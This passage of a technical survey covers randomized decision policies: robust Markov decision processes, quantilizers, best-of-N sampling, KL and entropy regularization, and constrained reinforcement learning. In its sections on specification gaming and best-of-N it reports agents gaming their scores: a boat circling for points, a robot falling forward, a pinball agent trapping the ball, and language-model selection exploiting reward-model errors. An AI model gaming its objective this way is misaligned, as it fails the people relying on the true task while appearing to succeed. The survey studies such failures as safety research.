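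*The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studies a planner who blocks links in a network to stop an opponent from using it, and who judges plans by their average result in the worst runs. Deterministic plans were often optimal. When randomizing improved the guarantee, it also did better on fresh data, by up to 19 percent on average. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) extends the approach to shops, which can draw their prices at random.

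The benefit of randomizing can vanish when the agent has a different goal. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2023, revised January 2026), Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov consider a doctor who has data on a limited number of patients and cares about a particular percentile of the results, such as the worst-off tenth. The doctor wants to minimize the greatest possible *regret*, the gap between the percentile achieved and the best achievable. If the data cover both treated and untreated patients, every rule has the same greatest regret, whether it randomizes or not. Suppose one treatment always scores 1 and the other always 0. Tossing a coin for each patient raises the guaranteed average to one half, but the worst-off tenth still scores 0.

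### Unknown odds over many steps

Many agents make a sequence of choices. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action. If the agent knows these probabilities, some deterministic policy is optimal. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied agents that know only a set of possible probabilities and want the highest guaranteed reward.

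Whether such an agent needs to randomize depends on how freely the odds can differ between its choices. In the traveller's one-step booking, suppose each flight can have its own chance of delay, so that the worst case is 0.7 for the short flight and 0.2 for the long one. No mixture can then guarantee more than 0.30, and she should book the short flight. If both flights must face the same weather, and so the same chance of delay, the mixture guarantees 0.43.

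Researchers call a set of possible odds *(s, a)-rectangular* if the odds for each action a in each state s can vary independently of the rest. For these sets, some deterministic policy is always optimal against the worst case. In an *s-rectangular* set, the odds still vary independently between states, but the odds for different actions in the same state can be linked. Wiesemann and colleagues show that the best policy may then have to randomize, although its probabilities can stay the same over time and a computer can find them efficiently. A designer who treats the odds for each action as unrelated gets a deterministic policy, but may be guarding against combinations of odds that cannot occur.

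The odds in different states may also be linked, as when one airline's reliability affects every leg of a journey. The best policy may then have to randomize and take account of everything that has happened so far. Even working out what a given policy guarantees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

Researchers have proposed many kinds of set between these extremes, hoping to keep the links without the difficulty. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that only s-rectangular sets, which include the (s, a)-rectangular ones, are manageable for every choice of rewards. The others are manageable only when rewards do not depend on the next state, and in that case an s-rectangular set would work just as well. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) treats a related problem as a game between the agent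 and nature, and gives exact conditions under which the agent has an optimal policy that does not randomize.

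## An agent whose stated goal leaves out some costs

Unlike the traveller who knew the odds only within a range, the person who sets an agent's goal often cannot list everything that matters to them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples from machine learning. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. In both cases, the score matched what the researchers wanted fairly well for ordinary behaviour, but badly for the behaviour that scored highest.

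If an agent knew which costs its goal left out, it could add them and apply the averaging argument. But it may know only that people's ordinary behaviour keeps those costs low on average. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, worked out how an agent can act in that case, and called such an agent a *quantilizer*.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

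A quantilizer needs a score for each action, a fraction q, and a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability and might reflect how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the top ones whose base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the top-scoring action.

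Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, P(a) for the agent's probability of taking it, and c(a) for its hidden cost, which is never negative. Taylor required the agent's average hidden cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs are:

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a), for every c ≥ 0.

This must hold even if a single action a carries all the cost. The condition then reduces to P(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q, so

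P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The agent therefore cannot take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. This cap also guarantees the original condition, because multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions yields that condition.

To get the highest average score under the cap, the agent should give the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second, and so on, until the probabilities add up to 1. By then it has covered actions with a total base probability of q, though the last of these may get only part of its allowance. Any other policy gives some probability to an action while a better-scoring one is still below its cap, and moving probability to the better-scoring action would raise the average score. The best policy under the cap is therefore the quantilizer.

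For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000, and the top-scoring one has a hidden cost of 1,000,000.

| Agent | Average score | Chance of the hidden cost | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% quantilizer | 950.5 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

In this example, an agent that always took the action with a score of 950 would do better than the quantilizer, because it would get almost the same score with no hidden cost. But the guarantee has to cover every possible hidden cost, including a cost of a million on that action. A deterministic policy can guarantee staying under the cap only if the base distribution takes the chosen action with probability q or more. As in matching pennies, choosing at random protects the agent against the worst case, which here is the worst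 placement of costs, even if no opponent is placing them. Randomness lowers the worst-case average cost but not the worst outcome, since the quantilizer still incurs the full million in one run in 100.

The cap also applies to delegating the task. An agent that only looks for a good enough score might build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to reach such a score. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution.

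If scores and hidden costs are in the same units, the quantilizer in the table does worse than plain imitation. Suppose instead that the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most 5. After hidden costs, the 10 percent quantilizer then guarantees 900.5 (950.5 − 50), which is more than any other q guarantees. Imitation guarantees 495.5, and the maximizer can end up at −4,000. If the limit is 20 instead of 5, the best q is 20 percent, and if it is 500 or more, the agent should imitate. A designer who doesn't know the limit has no sound way to set q and will be tempted to keep lowering it, because each small reduction raises the score and adds only a little risk.

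### Penalties for unusual actions

A designer might instead subtract a penalty for unusual actions from the score and have the agent take the action with the highest total. Carey points out that this loses the guarantee. In the example above, all 1,000 actions are equally usual, so they all get the same penalty and the agent still takes the top-scoring one.

An agent that always chooses action a can incur 1/γ(a) times the base distribution's average hidden cost. This multiple grows as the actions are divided more finely, because each one has a smaller base probability. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, each exact value has a base probability of zero and the possible loss has no limit. Carey applies this criticism to published methods that trained agents on a weighted sum of imitation and reward, though these methods were not designed to handle errors in the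 reward.

### When imitation or plain optimization does better

Carey divides an agent's true performance into the stated score and a hidden part, which can be good or bad. The hidden part of the human demonstrations must average at least −k. The policy with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part of a single action can be:

| Hidden part of an action | Policy with the best guarantee |
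|---|---|
| Limited benefit, unlimited harm | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited benefit, limited harm | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more |
| Unlimited benefit and unlimited harm | Imitating |

If hidden harm is at most c, maximizing guarantees at least the top score minus c, and imitation guarantees at least the average score of the demonstrations minus k. Carey proves that no mixture of the two can guarantee more than the better of them.

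When hidden benefits have no limit either, they can cancel out hidden harms in the demonstrations. Suppose people choose equally often between A, which has a hidden benefit of a million, and B, which has a hidden harm of a million, so the hidden effects average zero. If B has a slightly higher score, a 50 percent quantilizer always chooses B and causes the full harm every time. Only an agent that imitates people exactly is sure to keep the benefits that offset the harms.

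Taylor had raised this problem herself. Ordinary actions may have enormous long-run effects, good and bad, through chains of small consequences. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit that offset it. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a narrow task with few side effects than to an agent with wide freedom to act.

### Many choices in a row

The cap can also fail when an agent quantilizes each of several choices separately. In Taylor's example, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and scores the sum, and the base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. A 12.5 percent quantilizer that treats the games separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution picks such a pair only once in 64 times, so if all the hidden cost comes from these pairs, the agent incurs 64 times the base cost. A 12.5 percent quantilizer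 that ranks pairs of numbers chooses among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and incurs only 8 times the base cost. With ten separate choices at 10 percent each, the agent could incur ten billion times the base cost.

Ranking whole plans restores the guarantee but gives up most of the improvement. Over 100 such games, a 10 percent quantilizer that treats each game separately averages 0.95 per game. One that ranks whole plans averages about 0.55, because even the best tenth of random plans are mediocre.

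The multiplication can't happen if the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each choice. The total then stays within 1/q times the base cost, and a computer can find the best policy efficiently. But Taylor warned that this assumption can miss harm that lies in the pattern of choices. She imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million decisions, runs the record as software. One particular sequence might be a dangerous program. No single decision in it is more than twice as likely as under a coin toss, so adding up costs decision by decision would make a trader who produced it look at most twice as costly as the coin. (A quantilizer that treated each minute separately would have no reason to produce that sequence.)

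Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (*SPoRt*, 2025) measured how pessimistic the multiplied bound can be. They simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. A cautious base policy failed at most 0.9 percent of the time. They trained faster policies that could make any move at most α times as likely as the base policy did. Over 21 steps, the bound on the failure rate is 0.9 percent × α²¹, which is about 10 percent when α is 1.12 and reaches 100 percent when α is about 1.25.

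In 1,000 test runs at each setting, the upper estimate of the failure rate stayed near 2.5 percent over this whole range. For policies trained under the cap, it was still about 2.5 percent when α was 100. A policy trained without accounting for the hazard, and capped only afterwards, did much worse at that setting. The speed gains were modest, with trips about 2 percent shorter when α was 1.12 and 14 percent shorter when it was 100.

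### Experiments with human players

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simple simulations, each with a score that left something out. He ranked whole games that people had played, rather than single moves, and trained a network to imitate the highest-ranked ones.

- In **Mountain Car**, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
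- In **Hopper**, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over.
- In **Video Pinball**, the score was the game's own, but Carey counted it as cheating to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agent trapped it there.

The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, a 1 percent quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with a larger q barely improved on it. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory had predicted the reverse, since hidden benefits were limited only in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the networks learned from only a sample of human games and copied them imperfectly, neither of which the guarantee accounts for.

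The Hopper result came from imitating the right games. It can't be due to a random draw at each move, because the same position always led to the same action. Carey controlled the robot by averaging the movements that the network predicted for each joint.

### Picking the best of N samples

Another objection is that a quantilizer is a maximizer with a very short output. Suppose a fixed program generates a long list of draws from the base distribution. Roughly one entry in every 1/q is good enough for the quantilizer, so a maximizer could do as well by outputting the position of such an entry. The position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, a 10 percent quantilizer is like a maximizer that can output about 3.3 bits, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer is like one that can output about 20. The critic considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers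 had already decided that restricting an AI's output was not enough to make it safe.

A small q gives little protection, but how small q must be depends on the base distribution, which the argument leaves out. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A 25 percent quantilizer of their attempts adds two bits of selection to human behaviour, and it may make coffee every time. If the base distribution is instead random motor commands, almost all of which leave the robot twitching on the floor, q must be tiny for the robot to make coffee at all, and the guarantee is then worthless.

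It also matters whether the list is new each time. If the seed is fixed, the maximizer always picks the same entry, which could be one with a hidden cost. If the agent makes N new draws for each decision and takes the best, it can choose action a only if a is among them. The probability of that is at most Nγ(a), the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

Developers of language models often use this method, called *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N responses to a request, a second program called a *reward model* scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reward models learn from examples of what people prefer, and they make mistakes.

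Under the same cap, a 10 percent quantilizer's response ranks on average at the 95th percentile of the model's responses, while the best of 10 responses averages the 91st. A developer can approximate the quantilizer by generating 100 responses and picking one at random from the best 10, which keeps the cap at 10 and averages almost the 95th percentile.

Best-of-N looks closer to the base model by another common measure, the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(P(a)/γ(a)) over the actions the agent takes. For a 10 percent quantilizer, it is ln 10, or 2.30. For best-of-N, it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 when N is 10. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large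 Language Models* (2024) extends the analysis to a family of related measures. As these measures give more weight to the largest ratios, the bound rises to ln N, the logarithm of the cap.

### How more samples can make answers worse

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how best-of-N goes wrong. A language model gives one of three responses. The first two each have a probability of 49 percent and the third has 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third has an irrelevant feature that it likes. The average quality under several selection rules follows from these numbers:

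| Selection rule | Chance of the third response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2% | 0.74 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| 50% quantilizer | 4% | 0.88 |
| Coin toss between the two top-scoring responses | 50% | 0.65 |
| Ignore responses rarer than 5%, then take the top score | 0% | 0.90 |

With a few samples, the reward model mostly helps to choose the first response over the second, but with many samples, the third response will almost certainly be among them and be chosen.

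*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of responses can therefore find the best N and stop there.

They also tested two rules that add more randomness. *Soft best-of-N* draws one of the N responses with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, and *best-of-Poisson* chooses the number of samples at random. In a test where the reward model was wrong about only the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, well-tuned soft best-of-N improved true quality by about 10 percent over plain best-of-N once N reached about 50. But when they trained reward models on simulated preferences, tuning N in plain best-of-N also avoided the decline. When the reward model was always at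 odds with true quality, using the base model alone worked best.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on best-of-N's shortfall in quality. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as good responses become more likely to appear, and another, due to the reward model's errors, grows with √N, so no single N minimizes both. The paper's alternative gives zero probability to responses that score below a cut-off. Above the cut-off, the ratio of a response's probability to its base probability rises linearly with its score. Since scores have a maximum, so does this ratio, which makes the method similar to a quantilizer. Its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N eventually became less accurate with more samples, but the alternative did not.

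Whether best-of-N is inferior depends on how responses are judged. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures how often one response beats another, instead of average quality. By that standard, best-of-N is optimal with the right N, unlike earlier alternatives. Too large an N still does harm, so Sriraman and Block designed a variant that provably prevents this, though they say it may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses soft best-of-N to analyse how performance changes with the number of samples and the quality of the reward model.

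### Keeping a trained model close to its starting point

Developers also use reward models to train a language model, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its responses. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty applies to the policy's probabilities as a whole, so the best policy still randomizes, with P(a) proportional to γ(a)e^(score/β). (If the base distribution treats all actions alike, this amounts to an entropy bonus, a reward for being random.)

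A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small cap on how much more likely any response can become. Suppose the base model gives a disastrous response one time in a billion, and training raises this to one time in a hundred while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The disaster is now ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15, far below the 2.30 of a 10 percent quantilizer. The divergence stays small because it is an average weighted by how often the agent gives each response, and the agent rarely gives this one.

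Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that loosening the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

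Another difficulty is that the base distribution is usually itself an imitation, such as a model trained to predict the behaviour of a person the developer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that an agent can be close to the imitation, as measured by KL divergence, without being close to the person. In an unfamiliar situation, there is too little evidence to be sure what the person would do, so a good predictor assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If the imitation gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 10 percent quantilizer may take it 1 time in 100.

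Training and selection may also exploit different mistakes in the same reward model. In a small worked example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) finds that where a scoring error occurs changes which behaviour each method favours. The paper recommends keeping some evidence of quality separate from the score the system is trying to raise.

### Whether closeness or the draw does the work

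A quantilizer chooses at random and stays close to a base distribution. In the example with three responses, tossing a coin between the two top-scoring responses adds randomness without staying close to the base distribution, and it does worse than using the base model alone. The best rule in the table ignores rare responses and then always takes the top-scoring one that remains, which keeps it close to the base distribution without adding randomness.

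Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a similar rule on a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical responses. Where its predictions are poor, the response is probably unusual, and the rule subtracts a penalty from the score. It then takes the single response with the highest total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples:

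| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

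The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, about half of it on BigBench-Hard and less on MATH-500. The network had learned only from GSM8K problems. On the other two tests, choosing responses by typicality alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The penalty helped much less on GSM8K when the network learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's signals.

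Yu and colleagues consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including those that are really better. Their own rule, which they call *Caution*, evaluates each response separately.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar result for training. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model did much better when a KL penalty kept it close to the original model, but the penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Staying close to the original seems to help mainly because it keeps the model away from responses whose scores nobody has checked.

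Cloete and colleagues' simulated vehicle even had to act less randomly. Its policies drew each movement from a bell curve, and the faster policy could stay within the cap only if its curve was narrower than the base policy's. A base policy with a wide curve left more room for improvement.

So in these experiments, closeness to the base model explains most of the benefit. The errors were mostly in unusual responses, which a penalty could screen out. But the quantilizer's worst-case guarantee also covers harmful responses that look typical. Someone who knew the penalty rule could search for such a response with a high score, and the rule would choose it whenever it had the highest total among the candidates, which would be almost every time with enough samples. A 10 percent quantilizer would give the same response at most ten times as often as the base model does.

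## Reinforcement learning with a safety budget or an entropy bonus

A quantilizer suits a designer who cannot list every harm an agent might do. Other designers know which harm worries them but not how much reward would make up for it. The operator of a delivery robot, for instance, may be able to count collisions but not weigh them against reward. In *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards, the operator can give each action a cost as well as a reward and set a budget for the total cost. A Markov decision process with such a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*, and the agent's task is to earn the highest average reward that the budget allows.

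### A budget met on average

Suppose the robot can cross a busy yard, for a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1, or wait, for a reward and cost of 0. The budget limits its average cost to 0.5. If the robot crosses with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best permitted policy is to cross with probability 0.5. This gives an average reward of 0.5, while the only permitted deterministic policy, always waiting, gives 0. But the robot following the random policy still crosses in half its runs, and each of those runs has a cost of 1, twice the budget.

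The averaging argument doesn't rule out tossing a coin. It shows that some action in a lottery earns at least as much as the lottery does, and that some action has a cost no higher than the lottery's, but here those are different actions. If the operator could set a penalty of λ per unit of cost, crossing would be worth 1 − λ and waiting would be worth 0. The robot should then always cross if λ is below 1 and always wait if λ is above 1, and it would have no reason to toss a coin.

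The same thing happens in longer problems. If we plot each policy as a point, with its average cost on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis, a lottery between two policies lies on the line joining them. The policies therefore fill a region with straight edges and a deterministic policy at each corner. The best permitted policy is the highest point at or to the left of the budget. It is either a corner or a point on an edge, which is a mixture of two deterministic policies. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook for the general result that, under limits on average cost, some randomized policy that ignores the past is always optimal.

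An agent that remembers its past actions can sometimes stay within a budget without randomizing. Suppose the robot chooses whether to cross the yard 100 times in one run, with a budget of 50 for the whole run. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it earns an average reward of 50 per run but exceeds the budget in about 46 percent of runs. Crossing every second time instead earns exactly 50 and never exceeds the budget.

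### Limits that hold in every run

McMahan and Zhu argue that average cost is often the wrong thing to limit, because a policy with a good average can still let the agent come to harm in a particular run. As they put it, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". They study *anytime* limits, which require the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. Costs can be negative, as when the car refuels.

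A policy designed for an average limit can exceed an anytime limit by any amount, and reducing the budget may not help. If the operator cuts the robot's average budget from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot still crosses in one run in ten, each of those runs still has a safety cost of 1, and only a budget of zero would prevent these crossings.

Randomizing cannot help an agent meet a limit that must hold in every run. McMahan and Zhu prove that, when the probabilities are known, randomizing cannot raise the average reward under an anytime limit either. Wherever a randomized policy might take any of several actions, a deterministic policy can take the one that leads to the highest average reward. Any run that results could also have happened under the randomized policy, so the limit still holds.

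However, the agent does need to keep track of how much of its budget it has used. Suppose a car starts with 2 litres of fuel. Its first trip uses 1 or 2 litres, depending on traffic, and an optional second trip uses 1. A policy that ignores the fuel gauge must always skip the second trip, because the car might run out, but one that reads the gauge can make the trip whenever a litre is left. McMahan and Zhu therefore treat the total used so far as part of the agent's situation and remove every action that might exceed the budget. Standard methods can then solve the ordinary decision process that remains.

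The number of possible totals can be enormous, and finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent only has to accept or refuse a series of offers with known rewards and costs. In tests on random problems of this kind, the exact method took about a minute for 15 decisions. An approximate method that might exceed the budget by up to 10 percent handled 100 decisions in about 2 seconds. A designer who can't let the agent exceed the budget at all can run the approximate method with a slightly smaller budget. This reduced the reward only slightly in the tests, but it can reduce it a lot when a valuable action needs the whole budget.

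### Requiring a deterministic policy

Some designers want a deterministic policy even when the limit is only on average cost. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. He argues that deterministic policies are predictable, easy to implement and good for coordinating several agents.

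This requirement can reduce the reward, as it does for the robot that must always wait. It also makes planning harder. A computer can efficiently find the best randomized policy under an average limit, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard.

McMahan's method finds a near-optimal deterministic policy in a reasonable time. It searches for the lowest cost at which a policy can reach a given reward, rather than the highest reward within the budget, and it rounds the rewards to reduce the number of cases to check. The resulting policy stays within the budget, and its average reward falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most a margin the designer chooses. The method works for limits on average cost, on the total cost of every run, and on the running total at every moment, but not for a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, where even a good approximation is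 provably hard to find. The guaranteed running time is long for large problems because it grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states.

A deterministic policy is not necessarily safer in a single run. Suppose the robot crosses the yard only when its first order of the day has an even number, which happens on half of all days. This policy is deterministic and meets the average budget of 0.5, but it costs 1 on half of all days, as the coin flip does. To prevent high-cost runs, the operator has to limit the cost of every run.

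### Switching off the noise after training

A program that learns by trial and error needs to try different actions, so many training methods add random noise. The noise may affect each action separately, or it may alter the policy's settings once at the start of each run. *Policy gradient* methods adjust these settings in whatever direction seems to increase the average reward. After training, developers often switch off the noise and deploy the deterministic policy that remains.

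Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, explain that randomized controllers often fall short of the standards of reliability, safety and traceability for driving, industrial plants and robots. They also work out how much reward a developer can lose by training with noise and then removing it. With separate noise on each action, the deployed policy falls short of the best deterministic one by at most

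2Lσ√d,

where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of quantities the agent controls, and L measures how sharply the total reward responds to changes in the actions. For a robot arm with four motors, this is 4Lσ. The bound cannot be much tighter, because in some problems the loss is at least 0.28Lσ√d. When the noise affects the settings instead, d is the number of settings, which can be far larger.

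Less noise means a smaller loss but slower learning. With a fixed amount of noise, halving the remaining error makes the bound on the training data needed about 8 times larger, but part of the loss due to the noise never goes away. To remove that part, the developer must reduce the noise along with the error, and each halving then makes the bound 32 or 128 times larger, depending on how smoothly rewards and outcomes respond to the actions. These results assume that training cannot get stuck on a policy much worse than the best one. Montenegro and colleagues present them as proof that the approach can work, not as a method for choosing the noise.

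In a follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to problems with a budget. They prove that, under certain conditions, training with noise and then switching it off leads to the best deterministic policy. The noise must perturb an underlying deterministic policy. The robot's coin toss does not do this, because there is no action halfway between crossing and waiting. If the robot could cross at any speed from 0 to 1, with reward and cost both equal to the speed, it could always travel at 0.5, which would earn as much as the coin toss and keep every run within the budget.

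### The entropy bonus as an imaginary opponent

Other methods reward the agent for being random. The *entropy* of a policy in a given situation is

H(P) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a),

where P(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. *Maximum entropy reinforcement learning* adds α times the entropy to the reward, so that a larger α makes the agent more random. For a single decision with rewards r(a), the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r(a)/α).

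The bonus helps a program explore, but it also has an interpretation in terms of safety. Suppose an adversary who knows the agent's probabilities can add an amount u(a) to the reward for each action, subject to the limit

ln Σ e^(−u(a)/α) ≤ 0.

Let w(a) stand for e^(−u(a)/α). The limit then means that the w(a) add up to at most 1. Since u(a) = −α ln w(a), the average change in the agent's reward is

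Σ P(a)u(a) = αH(P) + α Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/w(a)).

The last sum is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 and the w(a) add up to no more than the P(a). It is zero when w(a) = P(a). The smallest average change that the adversary can impose is therefore αH(P), which is the entropy bonus. The adversary achieves this by adding −α ln P(a) to each reward, an amount that is larger for actions the agent takes less often. An agent trained with the bonus therefore behaves as if someone could shift the rewards away from its predictable choices.

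*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses this identity to prove a similar result for whole runs. An agent's average reward plus its entropy bonus equals the lowest average reward it could get under a certain set of altered reward functions. The set depends on the policy, and the adversary can make larger changes in some situations if it makes smaller ones in others.

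However, this adversary can only raise rewards. The w(a) are positive and add up to at most 1, so none can exceed 1 and u(a) is never negative. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that designers don't want protection against higher rewards. They replace the bonus with a penalty of α times the KL divergence from a policy that gives all n actions equal probability. This lowers the total by α ln n whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same, but the adversary can now lower some rewards if it raises others.

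The table shows both versions for two actions with rewards of 2 and 1 and α = 1. The agent takes action A with probability 73 percent.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Agent's probability | 73% | 27% |
| Worst change under the entropy bonus | +0.31 | +1.31 |
| Resulting reward | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Worst change under the KL penalty | −0.38 | +0.62 |
| Resulting reward | 1.62 | 1.62 |

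In both versions, the adversary's best move makes the two actions equally good. Under the KL penalty, the agent's average reward is at least 1.62 whatever permitted change the adversary makes. The adversary could push an agent that always took action A down to 1.31. Randomizing raises the guaranteed average by 0.31, but it lowers the average from 2 to 1.73 if nobody changes the rewards.

The KL version also resolves Eysenbach and Levine's puzzling finding that a larger α seemed to protect the agent against fewer reward functions. Under the entropy bonus, an adversary who changes the rewards for two actions equally must raise both by at least 0.69α, so a larger α excludes more small changes from those the agent is protected against. Under the KL penalty, the adversary can cut the reward for one of two actions by up to 0.69α, so a larger α protects the agent against bigger cuts, as one would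 expect.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid to collect a reward of 5 and loses 1 whenever it steps into water. Next to the goal, the adversary's best move is to reduce the reward for stepping towards the goal and raise the rewards for stepping aside. With a weak penalty, the agent behaves almost deterministically and has little protection. A strong penalty lets it withstand larger changes but lowers the average reward it can count on.

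This protection covers only moderate errors in the rewards. With n actions, the adversary can cut the reward for any one of them by at most α ln n. In the quantilizer example with 1,000 actions, one action had a hidden cost of a million. Covering that would require an α of about 145,000, which would make the agent choose almost uniformly at random.

### Tests with obstacles and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that an agent's average reward can have a guaranteed minimum across a range of environments that respond differently to its actions. This range is larger when the policy has more entropy. The result requires positive rewards, and the designer must train the agent on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original one. The pessimistic reward also includes a term for how random the environment is after each action, which is hard to estimate unless that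 randomness is the same everywhere.

In one simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way. The arm trained without a meaningful entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The arm trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got past. In another test, two robots, one of them trained with the bonus, had to put a peg in a hole while a search program looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both nearly always succeeded when the shift was small. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the robot trained with the bonus succeeded, and neither succeeded with larger shifts.

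An agent that picks among many routes at random will probably avoid a blocked one, wherever the obstacle is. This protects it more against the worst-placed obstacle than against a typical one, because if each route is equally likely to be blocked, an agent with a fixed route gets through just as often.

The bonus can also produce more useful randomness than adding the same noise everywhere. In a navigation task, the agent trained with the bonus moved precisely near unsafe areas and varied its route later, where there was more room. This variation often took it around a new L-shaped obstacle. An agent trained without the bonus could also get around the obstacle when the experimenters added noise to its actions, but the noise sent it into the unsafe areas.

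In a test with altered rewards, only the agents trained with the entropy bonus did well against the worst permitted change. This is unsurprising, because the worst-case reward was the ordinary reward plus an entropy term, which is close to what those agents had learned to maximize. The tests with obstacles and moved targets are better evidence, because the experimenters did not derive those changes from the training formula.

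When Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of objects in the simulation, the entropy bonus worked about as well as two methods designed for robustness, or better. But they do not present it as the best way to make an agent robust. The protection appeared only when α was fairly large, and it may not extend to the kinds of change engineers usually plan for.

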